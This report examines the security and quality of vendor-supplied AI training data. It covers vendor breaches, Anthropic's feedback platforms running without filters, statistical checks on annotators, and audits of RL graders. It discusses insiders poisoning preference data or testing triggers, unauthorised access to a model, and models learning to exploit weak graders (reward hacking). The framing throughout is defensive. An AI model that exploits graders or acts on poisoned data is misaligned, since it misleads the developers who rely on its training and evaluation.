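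A vendor that vets its workers poorly can hire an attacker and give them permission to write training data, so the attacker needs no leak or break-in.

### Scale's open documents

In June 2025 Business Insider reviewed dozens of Scale AI's Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. They included confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI, and some were editable, according to TechRepublic. The company blog Watsoo, citing the New York Post, says the files also exposed email addresses and pay details.

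The story came out a few weeks after Meta invested in Scale, when Google was already planning to stop working with Scale because it feared leaks to a competitor. Anyone with the right link could apparently see some of the information Google wanted to protect.

Scale said it was investigating thoroughly and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems. Meta declined to comment, and Google and xAI did not immediately respond to the Post. Watsoo says there is no evidence that the open files led to a breach.

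Reporters read some of the training materials, and outsiders could also have altered the editable files. These were project documents, and access to them did not by itself let anyone edit the finished data that Scale delivered to its customers. There is no public evidence that anyone tampered with either. Google Docs keeps a history of changes, so Scale should have been able to check the documents for edits by strangers.

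The links are probably public because sending everyone the same link saves a lot of work for a vendor that adds hundreds of people to a project in one week and removes many of them the next. But the link keeps working for people who have left the project, including anyone the vendor has banned.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor's breach began with LiteLLM, a widely used third-party open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Attackers compromised the library in March 2026. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*. The security training organisation SANS (2026) noted in a diary of the attacks that Mercor was the first to confirm officially that the wider hacking campaign had reached it.

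Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told The Record that the security team had "moved promptly to contain and remediate the incident" and that outside forensics experts were helping to investigate. She did not immediately answer questions about how much the intruders had taken.

The largest claims come from Lapsus$, a hacking gang that said it had Mercor's data and was selling it. The Record reported the amount as hundreds of gigabytes, while SANS reported about 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code. A gang selling stolen data has a reason to exaggerate. It is also hard to tell from the total whether training data was included, because text takes up little space. At 20 kilobytes each, 10,000 written tasks would fill 200 megabytes, or 0.005% of 4 terabytes.

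Fortune (2026) reported that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data, but said the reports that it had compromised customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) went further than Mercor had, stating that the attack had exposed the methods behind leading language models.

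After the breach, Meta paused its work with Mercor, which left some contractors unable to log hours. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed any of its proprietary training data. Anthropic was also investigating. Mercor faced a class action lawsuit affecting more than 40,000 people.

Mercor's business does not appear to have suffered much. Its revenue kept growing, and it has since told investors that OpenAI and Anthropic are among its top customers. Meta is not among the customers named, but the list may be incomplete. This suggests that most of the large customers were satisfied with Mercor's response or had no easy alternative, but it does not show what the intruders read or changed.

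The intruders plausibly copied training data, but Mercor has not confirmed it. Hagberg's statement covered only the containment of the incident, not whether the intruders' access would have let them alter data. There is no public evidence that they altered any. A gang that makes money from stolen files would gain nothing by secretly editing preference comparisons, but someone who bought access from it might.

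Customers can use delivery dates to narrow down which data may have been altered. If a lab received a batch in February and kept its own copy, an intruder who entered Mercor's systems in March could not have changed that copy. The data at risk was whatever Mercor held during the intrusion, including batches it delivered before it regained control. A lab could recheck those batches first, or compare them with copies saved before the attack.

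### Anthropic's feedback platforms

The largest of these security failures happened on a lab's own systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the platforms where contractors talk to its models and judge the answers. Anthropic normally runs filters that block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. These filters did not run on the feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

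About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 per person. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers. The same fault turned off the logging that should have sent dangerous exchanges to reviewers, but the raw transcripts survived.

The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic says many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker considered in its report. It also concedes that before April 2026 a malicious actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

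This admission matters more for the integrity of the data than the missing filters do. An attacker with such a job would have had permission to submit human feedback and could have talked at length to the models. Those conversations would have let the attacker test triggers and see how the model behaves, at least on whatever version the platform offered.

Reading all the exchanges by hand would have taken about 1,100 working years at one a minute, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the human users had written for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour so that the developer can fix it.

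Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, a random sample of that size would have had about a 5% chance of missing every concerning transcript even if there were 34 of them. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

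The search was designed to find people seeking help with weapons. It could not be expected to find poisoned data, because a dishonest preference comparison or a doctored agent trace need not mention biology. The review is therefore fairly good evidence that contractors did not misuse the models for weapons, but almost no evidence about whether any of them tampered with training data. Contractors could have submitted bad data in their own tasks, as on any project, but Anthropic has disclosed no evidence that they did.

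Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, in February 2026. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems remain unknown. The blogger thezvi (2026) agrees in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this is the right thing to worry about, and stresses how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect.

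Anthropic also disclosed a separate incident on the same platforms, which it discovered in April 2026 through an outside tip. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used models they were not assigned to. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without the biological filters. The route the contractors used had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It says nobody took the models' weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

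This was mainly a failure to control access, because being able to use a model does not let anyone edit its training data. thezvi thinks the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons, and would worry most about distillation. A contractor might also have used the model to write submissions and passed them off as human work. There is no evidence that anyone read or altered training data in this incident.

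This may be the incident that SiliconANGLE (2026) described on 22 April, drawing on a source who had spoken to Bloomberg. A group had been using Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors, reportedly with the help of information from the Mercor breach. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Both accounts involve the same model and a vendor's staff in the same month, but SiliconANGLE describes members of an online forum, while Anthropic's report mentions only contractors. If the reported link to Mercor is right, a leak at one company helped outsiders get into a system connected with another.

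### Limiting and screening access

Least access means giving each person only the files and functions that their task requires. Someone who chooses between two fixed answers does not need open-ended chat access to a frontier model, and someone who reads the guidelines does not need permission to edit them.

This matters even if vendors screen their recruits well. The table shows the chance that at least one malicious person ends up with open-ended access, assuming one applicant in 10,000 is malicious.

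| People with open-ended access | No screening | Screening that stops 80% of malicious applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 99% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 10% |

The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, but the pattern holds for other low rates. Among 50,000 people, even good screening will probably let someone through. Cutting the number of people with access by 90% reduces the risk more than the screening does, and doing both reduces it much more than either alone.

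Scale switched off public sharing, which is a basic way to limit access to those who need it. Anthropic's filters were missing from the feedback platforms until April 2026. Restoring them limits what a contractor can get from a model, but not what the contractor can submit.

Vetting varies widely between vendors. Mercor required a background check for Katya, whereas a former manager on Scale's Bulba project said nobody did background checks. A lab could set one standard for all its vendors and make it stricter for people with more access. If each check cost $100, checking 50,000 people would cost $5 million, which is small compared with the $560 million that model developers paid Mercor alone in half a year. Delay may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because a two-week check is of little use on a three-day project.

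Background checks can reveal a criminal record or a false identity, but not the intentions of someone with a clean past. Anthropic's statement that an attacker could probably have got a vendor job "before April 2026" suggests that screening has since become stricter. It is not clear how much stricter, or whether other labs have made similar changes.

### Separating projects

Vendors would limit the damage from a break-in by keeping each customer's data in its own storage, with its own passwords and staff. An intruder who got into one customer's project would then still have to break into the next. Because Mercor worked for Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, a breach at Mercor set off reviews at all three. Many vendors already use codenames, which keep contractors from learning who the customer is but don't stop an intruder who can read the vendor's database.

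Complete separation would make some fraud harder to catch. A vendor can discover that one person is running 40 accounts only by comparing accounts across projects. It could keep identity records and device checks in one central system and store the customers' tasks separately. The central system would be an attractive target, though, because it would hold everyone's documents.

Separation also costs money and slows work down, because specialists often move between projects and supervisors reuse tools. Mercor has not said publicly how it separated its customers' data before the breach, or whether it has changed this since. A lab worried about the risk could host the work on its own platform, as OpenAI does with Feather, but it would still need the other controls, because Anthropic's trouble occurred on its own feedback platforms.

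### Logs and outside audits

A useful log records who opened or changed each item, and when. Without one, a company that discovers a break-in may be unable to tell whether the intruder altered anything. The log must also be stored where the intruder can't edit it.

Logs help most if a person or program reads them promptly. Anthropic took 90 minutes to contain the contractors' unauthorised access after learning of it, but the route had been open for weeks and the warning came from outside. Responding in nine minutes would have made almost no difference to the total exposure. If the route had been open for three weeks, an alert on the first day would have cut the exposure by about 95%.

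After a lab identifies the affected items, it still has to keep them out of later training, and this step can also fail. Anthropic asked an instance of its model Mythos 5 to review part of the Risk Report, and the model pointed out that a mechanism for excluding data from training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic called its criticisms fair. The mechanism was not designed specifically for vendors' data, but a lab would need something similar to clean up after a breach.

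An audit by the lab or an outside firm can test whether these controls work. The auditor might try to open one customer's files with another project's account, or ask for the complete history of 50 delivered items. But an audit covers only the systems and dates it examines, and an audit limited to vendors would not have found the missing filters on Anthropic's own platforms.

Little is known about how many labs demand such audits of their vendors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can require an outside review of its risk reports but has not asked for one. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. The Next Web reported that, as of August 2026, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

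## Checking workers and labels with statistics

Access controls and logs show who opened an item, but not whether its author worked carefully. A vendor can check that by comparing a contractor's answers with known answers or with other contractors' answers. Both comparisons work best on short tasks that many people can do.

### Gold questions

Vendors mix gold questions, whose answers they already know, into the ordinary work. If a worker gets a share e of them wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n questions is

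1 - (1 - e)^n

A careless worker who fails 10% of gold questions has an 88% chance of failing at least one of 20. An honest worker who fails 2% has a 33% chance. If 50 of 1,000 workers were careless, a vendor that dismissed anyone who failed at least one of the 20 would remove about 44 careless workers and 315 honest ones.

The vendor can raise the number of failures it tolerates, ask more questions, or do both.

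| Gold questions | Failures that lead to removal | Careless workers removed (10% error rate) | Honest workers removed (2% error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 or more | 88% | 33% |
| 20 | 2 or more | 61% | 6% |
| 20 | 3 or more | 32% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 5 or more | 98% | 5% |
| 100 | 6 or more | 94% | 1.5% |

With 20 questions, a higher threshold keeps more honest workers but also more careless ones. The careless worker fails 2 questions on average and the honest one 0.4, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.6, so their results often overlap. With 100 questions, the averages are 10 and 2, and the standard deviations are 3 and 1.4. The gap between the averages grows fivefold, while the standard deviations grow only by the square root of five, or about 2.2 times, so the results overlap less. However, workers must be paid for answering these questions, which produce no new data. Answering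 100 ten-minute comparisons takes each worker about 17 hours.

These figures apply to workers who do not adjust their effort to the test. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* analyses workers who choose how much care to take, knowing that a bonus depends on the result. In an ordinary statistical test, the error rate falls exponentially as the sample grows. When workers choose their effort in this way, the company's loss compared with an ideal contract shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 20 gold questions to 80 would cut that loss by a factor of about 2.4.

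Gold questions are harder to choose for preference comparisons, because many pairs of answers have no correct winner. The same paper recommends pairs that look like the ordinary work and in which the better answer is nearly certain. Near-certainty matters because careful raters can disagree. If 95% of them prefer answer A, a careful rater fails the question 5% of the time, and someone clicking at random fails it 50% of the time. If only 60% prefer A, the failure rates are 40% and 50%, and the vendor needs nearly 40 times as many questions to tell the two raters apart equally well. The pairs need to look like ordinary work because a worker who can spot the test questions can be careful only on those. In the paper's trial, gold questions chosen this way revealed more about annotators' behaviour than the traditional survey method of instructing people to pick a particular option.

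Neither property helps against a contractor who pastes every task into a chatbot, because a good chatbot will probably give the right answer to a question on which nearly everyone agrees. The paper also uses a reward model to select its gold questions, which may favour pairs that are easy for other models too.

### Agreement between workers

When a vendor has no known answers, it can give the same item to several people and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because reviewers who accept most items will often agree by chance. If two reviewers each accept 90 of the same 100 rubrics, choosing them at random, they will still agree on about 82.

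Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. If the two reviewers agree on 84 rubrics, κ is (0.84 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82), or 0.11, which is barely better than chance. If each had accepted 50 rubrics and they still agreed on 84, p_e would be 0.50 and κ would be 0.68.

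Kappa compares two people who judge every item. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows for missing ratings, so it suits a project where each contractor sees only some of the items. Alpha is 1 - D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It can also give larger differences more weight. A common version squares the differences, so on a five-point scale, a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5.

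Low agreement does not prove that raters were careless. Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer the same answer in each pair, and the answers appear in random order. Two careful raters would then agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of pairs, giving a κ of 0.36. A vendor that required a κ of 0.6 would have to dismiss honest raters, drop difficult comparisons or pressure raters to adopt the same taste. *Users as Annotators* (2025) calls this a fundamental challenge for quality control, since preference data often has no true label to check against.

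Having an expert check the raters has the same problem, because the expert also has preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes showing raters the same pair again to see whether they make the same choice. A rater with an unusual but stable preference will tend to do so, while one who clicks at random will do so only half the time. But a rater who always picks the longer answer will also pass, as will one who asks the same chatbot both times and gets the same reply.

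### The Dawid-Skene method

If several people label an item and disagree, the simplest solution is a majority vote, but this gives a careless worker the same say as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the labels and the workers' accuracy together. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), an overview of the field, describes their model as one of the most influential in crowdsourcing. The method needs no gold questions and runs as follows:

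1. Make a first guess at each label, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each worker's answers with the current labels to estimate how often that worker is right.
3. Work out the probability of each label again, giving more weight to the workers who now look more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

For a yes-or-no question, step 3 updates the odds of yes with each worker's answer. If a worker's accuracy is a, a yes multiplies the odds by a/(1 - a), and a no divides them by the same amount. For example, if a worker who is 90% accurate says yes and two who are 60% accurate say no, the yes multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each no divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds of yes are now 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8, even though the majority said no.

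The method then returns to step 2. On this item it credits the first worker with 0.8 of a correct answer and the other two with 0.2 each. If the first worker's credits over 50 items add up to 44, the new estimate of that worker's accuracy is 88%.

*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows that the calculation amounts to a weighted vote. In the example, the accurate worker's vote equals 5.4 votes from the others. A worker who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so that worker's yes counts as evidence for no. Even a saboteur who always picked the worst answer would become useful once the method had enough of their answers.

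More elaborate versions estimate separate error rates for each true label, so they can describe a reviewer who catches every bad item but also rejects many good ones. On a five-point scale, the full version needs 20 numbers per worker. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) states that this version often overfits small datasets, treating chance patterns as real habits. Checking contractors who each do a few dozen items may therefore require the simple version.

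The method can also settle on a bad solution, because it is guaranteed to reach a point where the estimates stop improving, but not the best such point (*Online Crowdsourcing*, 2015). If most workers misread a guideline in the same way, majority voting produces the wrong starting labels, and step 2 then marks down the few people who read it correctly.

The method has similar trouble with matters of taste, because it assumes each item has one true label. If 40% of careful raters prefer short answers and 60% prefer long ones, the method will tend to record the 40% as inaccurate and give their labels less weight.

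### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Agreement can also determine pay. The simplest scheme pays workers when their answers match, but this rewards them for guessing the popular answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph. If she expects others to write only "lynx", she earns more by leaving out "Iberian".

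*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a better scheme called peer prediction, which pays a rater for how well her report predicts another rater's. The company must know in advance how raters tend to rate good and bad items. In the paper's example, half of all products are good, and a rater likes a good product with probability 85% and a bad one with probability 45%.

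From these figures the company can calculate that the second rater will like the product with probability 71% if the first likes it and 54% if the first dislikes it. Even a rater who dislikes the product should therefore expect the next one to like it, so under simple matching she would lie and say she likes it.

Peer prediction instead pays her according to

score = ln P(the other rater's report, given her report)

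If she truthfully reports a dislike, the company assigns a 54% probability to a "like" from the other rater and 46% to a "dislike". These match her own beliefs, so her expected score is 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = -0.69. If she falsely reports a like, the company assigns 71% and 29%, and her expected score falls to 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = -0.75. With logarithmic scoring, a person's expected score is highest when the stated probabilities match her real beliefs. The company can add a constant to make the payments positive, and scale them up so that careful work is worth the effort.

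Truth-telling is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But always reporting a like is also an equilibrium. If all the raters do it, each scores ln 0.71 = -0.34, while anyone who honestly reports a dislike gets ln 0.54 = -0.62. Raters also score higher this way than the average of about -0.63 they get when everyone is honest.

Miller and colleagues suggest collecting all the reports before randomly choosing whom to compare each rater with, and calling in an outside expert when the pattern looks suspicious. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that for yes-or-no opinions, a company can redesign the payments so that honesty pays best. But *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that if the company doesn't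 know how opinions are distributed, a large class of schemes can never pay workers more for honesty than for agreeing to swap the labels, so that everyone writes "yes" for no and "no" for yes.

Preference comparisons pose a further problem because a rater may see whether one answer is slightly or far better, but can often report only which is better. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) found that most equilibria of several well-known peer prediction schemes disappear when people know more than they can report.

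The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, does not require the company to know how opinions are distributed. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k scores

ln(x_k/y_k) + x_1 × ln(p_1/x_1) + ... + x_m × ln(p_m/x_m)

where x is the actual share who gave each answer, y is the (geometric) average of everyone's predictions, and p is this person's own prediction. The first term rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of raters call a reply condescending and the average prediction was 20%, those raters get ln 1.5 = +0.41. The other terms reward accurate predictions, and add up to zero at best.

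This scheme rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A rater who finds the reply condescending will expect that view to be more common than a rater who doesn't, so she should also expect the group to underestimate how common it is. The argument assumes that the group is large, that its members started with the same beliefs, and that everyone else answers honestly. As Lehmann notes, other researchers have shown that dishonest equilibria can be at least as rewarding under this scheme too.

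### What happened when people played for money

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested a form of peer prediction on Mechanical Turk. In each round of a 20- or 30-round game, players secretly received one of two sweets and reported which one they had. In one version, three players earned most if they all claimed to have M&M's, whatever they had received. By the end, about 46% of the 103 games had settled on that claim and 5% on the truth. The researchers then tried two payment rules that made identical claims unstable or badly paid. Players stopped coordinating on identical claims, but no game settled on honest reporting.

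When the researchers instead offered a flat reward of $0.90, two thirds of players were truthful throughout. The experiment favoured flat pay in one respect, because telling the truth took no effort. Raters need effort to read two long answers, and a flat fee gives them no reason to make it. Players could also see what the others had claimed in earlier rounds, information that a vendor could easily hide.

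Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such schemes and calls the evidence for them "sparse and weak". Most tests of the Bayesian truth serum told people that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the scoring. That statement alone seems to work. In one experiment, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. The hypothetical figure fell to 47% when people were given the statement about honesty. But the statement isn't always true, and contractors who do thousands of tasks might well stop believing it.

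A more practical option may be to score people against a trusted group. Lehmann describes a trial in which 1,284 people from Prolific made forecasts. Some were told they would earn most by predicting what a separate team of proven forecasters had said. They were more accurate than people on flat pay and about as accurate as people paid for matching the real outcomes. A vendor could pay raters for matching a small panel of experts whose answers they can't see, though the raters would then be trying to imitate that panel's taste.

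Computer simulations can test payment schemes on far more data. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, ran several on three million assessments that students on the online course platform edX gave one another. But the students weren't offered these payments, so the simulations can't show how people would respond to them.

### Workers who make the same mistakes

Agreement measures, the Dawid-Skene method and basic peer prediction all treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, which is reasonable only if workers err independently. *Snorkel* (2017) states that Dawid-Skene assumes one worker's answer gives no information about another's once the true label is known.

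Suppose two workers each get 30% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 42% of the questions, which the vendor can send to a third person, and are both wrong on only 9%. If they instead paste in the same answers from a model that is wrong on 30%, they agree on every question, which gives a perfect kappa of 1, but are both wrong on 30%.

Adding a careful third worker doesn't solve the problem. The two workers who copy the model outvote her whenever she disagrees with it, so majority voting adopts all of the model's answers. If she is 90% accurate and her errors are independent of the model's, the Dawid-Skene method estimates that the copiers are 100% accurate and that she is 66% accurate, because that is how often she matches the model. A vendor that dropped its lowest-scoring worker would drop the only one who wasn't copying.

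Contractors who use different chatbots are not independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula used earlier for vendors with shared errors, averaging three such models leaves 85% of a single model's error variance, while averaging three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would leave 47% of a single person's.

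Those models are old, but newer ones may not do better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. A lab that adds an AI judge as a tiebreaker may therefore add another vote for the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of automated judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

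Collusion has the same effect as copying. Someone who runs many accounts can also share the gold questions among them once one account has seen the questions. Assigning items at random makes it less likely that two of these accounts judge the same item.

A vendor can also check for copying by looking for mistakes that workers share. On questions with four options, two independent workers who are each wrong 10% of the time will choose the same wrong option on about 0.3% of items, if wrong choices are spread evenly. Over 200 questions, they would share less than one mistake on average, whereas a pair who copy each other would share about 20. The test requires questions with known answers, and some honest pairs will look suspicious because many people make the same mistake on certain questions.

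### Scoring workers against a chatbot

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to deal with copied AI answers. It builds on a scheme from *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) that scores two workers by how often their answers match on the same question, minus how often they match on different questions. Under that scheme, someone who always says yes matches others equally often in both cases and scores zero, but someone who copies a chatbot still scores well if others copy it too.

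In Zhang and colleagues' method, the company labels the questions with its own chatbot, then compares workers only across questions to which the chatbot gave the same answer. Where the chatbot preferred answer A, a worker who copies a chatbot's answers also picks A nearly every time. The copier therefore agrees with other workers no more often on the same question than on different ones, and the score is close to zero. Careful workers still agree more on the same question, because they notice things about it that the chatbot's label doesn't capture.

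The researchers tested this on 10,461 real preference comparisons. They replaced up to 20% of the raters with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, and replaced others with cheats who answered at random or usually gave the most common label. They then measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen real rater above a randomly chosen cheat, where 50% is no better than guessing. Their score did this 85% of the time on average, compared with 68% for Dawid-Skene and 65% for simple agreement. In the worst tenth of trials, their score fell to 77% or below and Dawid-Skene fell to 41% or below, which means Dawid-Skene tended to rank the cheats above the real raters.

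When all the cheats were random or biased, older methods such as Dawid-Skene often did better than the new score. If the company computes the score with a different chatbot from the one the workers use, much of the agreement that comes from copying remains. The score is also unreliable against workers who form an honest opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's. Finally, it depends on people agreeing with one another in ways that the models do not reproduce. They did so in the test, which used GPT-4 and older or smaller models, but newer models may predict human preferences better and leave less of this agreement to measure.

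Researchers now apply peer prediction to the models themselves. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps a judge predict other models' answers, and uses the score for evaluation and training. Shared errors are a concern with this method too.

### What vendors and labs use

Labs and vendors publish little about which of these methods they use. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, which has a co-author at Meta, describes current annotation as relying on an honour code or on cumbersome expert checks, but this is a general remark, not a survey of vendors.

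*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives the fullest account of a real project, in which researchers and a vendor collected a preference dataset called Community Alignment. Annotators' training included attention tests, and the team removed anyone who failed two or more. During the main collection, the remaining annotators had to explain 28% of their choices in writing. The team audited these explanations and removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, copied and pasted them, or appeared to have written them with AI. It removed more than 350 annotators altogether.

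The two-failure rule resembles the second row of the table above, though the paper may not have used 20 tests. The written explanations also give reviewers something to read, whereas a preference comparison normally records only a click. They don't prove that the rater made the choice, because a chatbot can supply both the answer and the explanation.

None of this transfers easily to expert work. Twenty gold tasks of three hours each, at $150 a task, would cost $3,000 per contractor and take 60 hours. Having three experts write every task would triple the cost and produce three different rubrics, with no simple way to count agreement. Contractors also do too few tasks for reliable statistics. Even a perfect review of all 20 tasks someone wrote would give no more evidence about their error rate than 20 gold questions would. A contractor who gets 10% of tasks wrong would still have a 12% chance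 of making no errors in 20 tasks.

A vendor can instead repeat smaller parts of the job. A second expert can solve the problem without seeing the first one's answer, or mark a few sample responses against the rubric, and the vendor can compare the results. The second expert should not use the same chatbot as the first, and ideally should have different training.

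## Checking tasks, origins and trained models

For expert data, a lab can learn more than worker statistics show by testing the tasks, tracing where each one came from, and studying a model trained on them.

### Running the reference solution

The first check on an RL task is to run the grader on the answer its author supplied as correct, called the reference solution. If it fails, the grader, the environment or the answer is broken. A program can run this check without human help. Rajan began with 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and dropped one because its reference solution did not work.

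The check is especially useful when an AI has written the tests. Rajan had a model write extra tests for 11 tasks that scored poorly in the audit. An AI judge that only read the new tests approved repairs to 10 of the 11. In a second run, Rajan first tried each new test on the correct solution, and 65 of 105 wrongly rejected it. In one of them, the model mistook a function that turns ordinary characters into HTML codes for one that does the reverse. With retries, the model repaired 9 of the 11 tasks for $3.60 in fees. Rajan still relied on the judge's opinion that the new tests would reject the wrong solutions, so the true number of repaired tasks may be lower.

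A reference solution can pass an unfair grader because it meets requirements that the author forgot to put in the instructions. A blind solve, in which a second expert works from the instructions alone, is a better way to find these missing requirements. One founder told Epoch AI that a task no model solves may be impossible, unless another annotator has solved it blind. A three-hour blind solve at $50 an hour costs $150, so it makes most sense for tasks that models always fail.

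### Trying wrong solutions

A lab can check whether a grader is too loose by giving it answers it should reject. Rajan's audit did this in up to three rounds. In the first round, a model wrote wrong fixes that passed the tests on 9 of the 49 tasks. The model then received the logs of its failures, and its wrong fixes passed the tests on another 5 tasks over the next two rounds. Stopping after one round would have missed more than a third of the weak graders the audit found. The whole audit cost about $6 in fees, or 12 cents a task.

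A grader that rejects every wrong solution in a test may still be weak. Suppose it accepts 2% of the wrong solutions a model might write. A test with ten wrong solutions would miss this flaw 82% of the time, but 64 wrong attempts during training would have a 73% chance of including at least one that passes. Environment builders look for reward hacks before delivery, according to Epoch AI's interviews, but they have not published how many wrong solutions they try.

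### Reading model attempts

Some faults appear only when a model works in the environment repeatedly. Auriel W's *I Don’t Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro* describes environments that don't fully reset, so one attempt starts with files or settings left over from the last. The model then earns or loses reward for things it didn't do. Other environments silently return a default value when a request takes too long, which teaches the model that certain actions always succeed. Running the reference solution once in a fresh environment would probably reveal neither fault.

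Auriel W has read thousands of attempts over five years and recommends recording whether the model or the environment caused each failure. She also wants environments to stop with an error when something breaks, so that the lab can exclude the attempt from training.

If a reviewer paid $50 an hour takes 20 minutes to read one attempt, reading 64 attempts at a single task costs about $1,070, which is more than many tasks cost to buy. A lab can read a sample instead, but the sample should include attempts from late in training, when the model has had time to learn what the grader wrongly rewards.

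### AI auditors and expert review

AI agents can do much of this reading. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro is the best-documented example from a frontier lab. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways.

Agents based on Codex, the company's coding tool, received each task's software and could run tests, inspect files and study how models had failed. Access to the surrounding code helped them tell a truly missing requirement from one that a programmer could work out. The agents made several independent passes, then a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This process confirmed 200 of the 286 flags, or 70%.

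Separately, five trained software engineers reviewed each task. They judged it from the instructions, tests and reference solution before looking at the automated analysis, and escalated disagreements. They confirmed 249 of the filter's flags, or 87%. If the engineers were right, the other 13% were false, and the agents and researcher missed at least 49 broken tasks. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. These were the engineers' most common finding for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents reported them for 4.1%. Running wrong solutions against the tests would help catch these faults.

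The engineers did 1,430 individual reviews. If each review took an hour at $50 an hour, reviewing would cost $250 a task, more than the cheapest RL tasks cost. OpenAI has not said whether it audits purchased tasks in the same way.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built a more general system and released it in May 2026. It works as follows:

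1. A collecting agent downloads the benchmark and puts every task into one standard format, with links to its instructions, tests, reference solution and environment.
2. An auditing agent, which in the main audit was Claude Opus 4.7, inspects these files for faults in the instructions, the environment or the grading. It can also read recorded attempts if the benchmark has them.
3. The agent rates each fault as minor or major, cites the file that contains the evidence, and suggests a repair.
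4. For a sample of the findings, human experts check whether the fault is real.

In a typical environment fault, a task includes an instruction to search a project's history with a program that the environment doesn't contain. The system reported major faults in about a quarter of 34,285 tasks. To test its accuracy, the researchers checked some findings by hand and compared others with faults that people had independently identified. The figures in brackets also include partial matches.

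| Test | Known faults the system found | Share of its findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' review of 56 major findings | – | 73% (91%) |
| Repairs by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 | 14 of 21 (17 of 21) | 58% (71%) |
| Faults listed for BixBench | 15 of 24 (19 of 24) | 50% (71%) |
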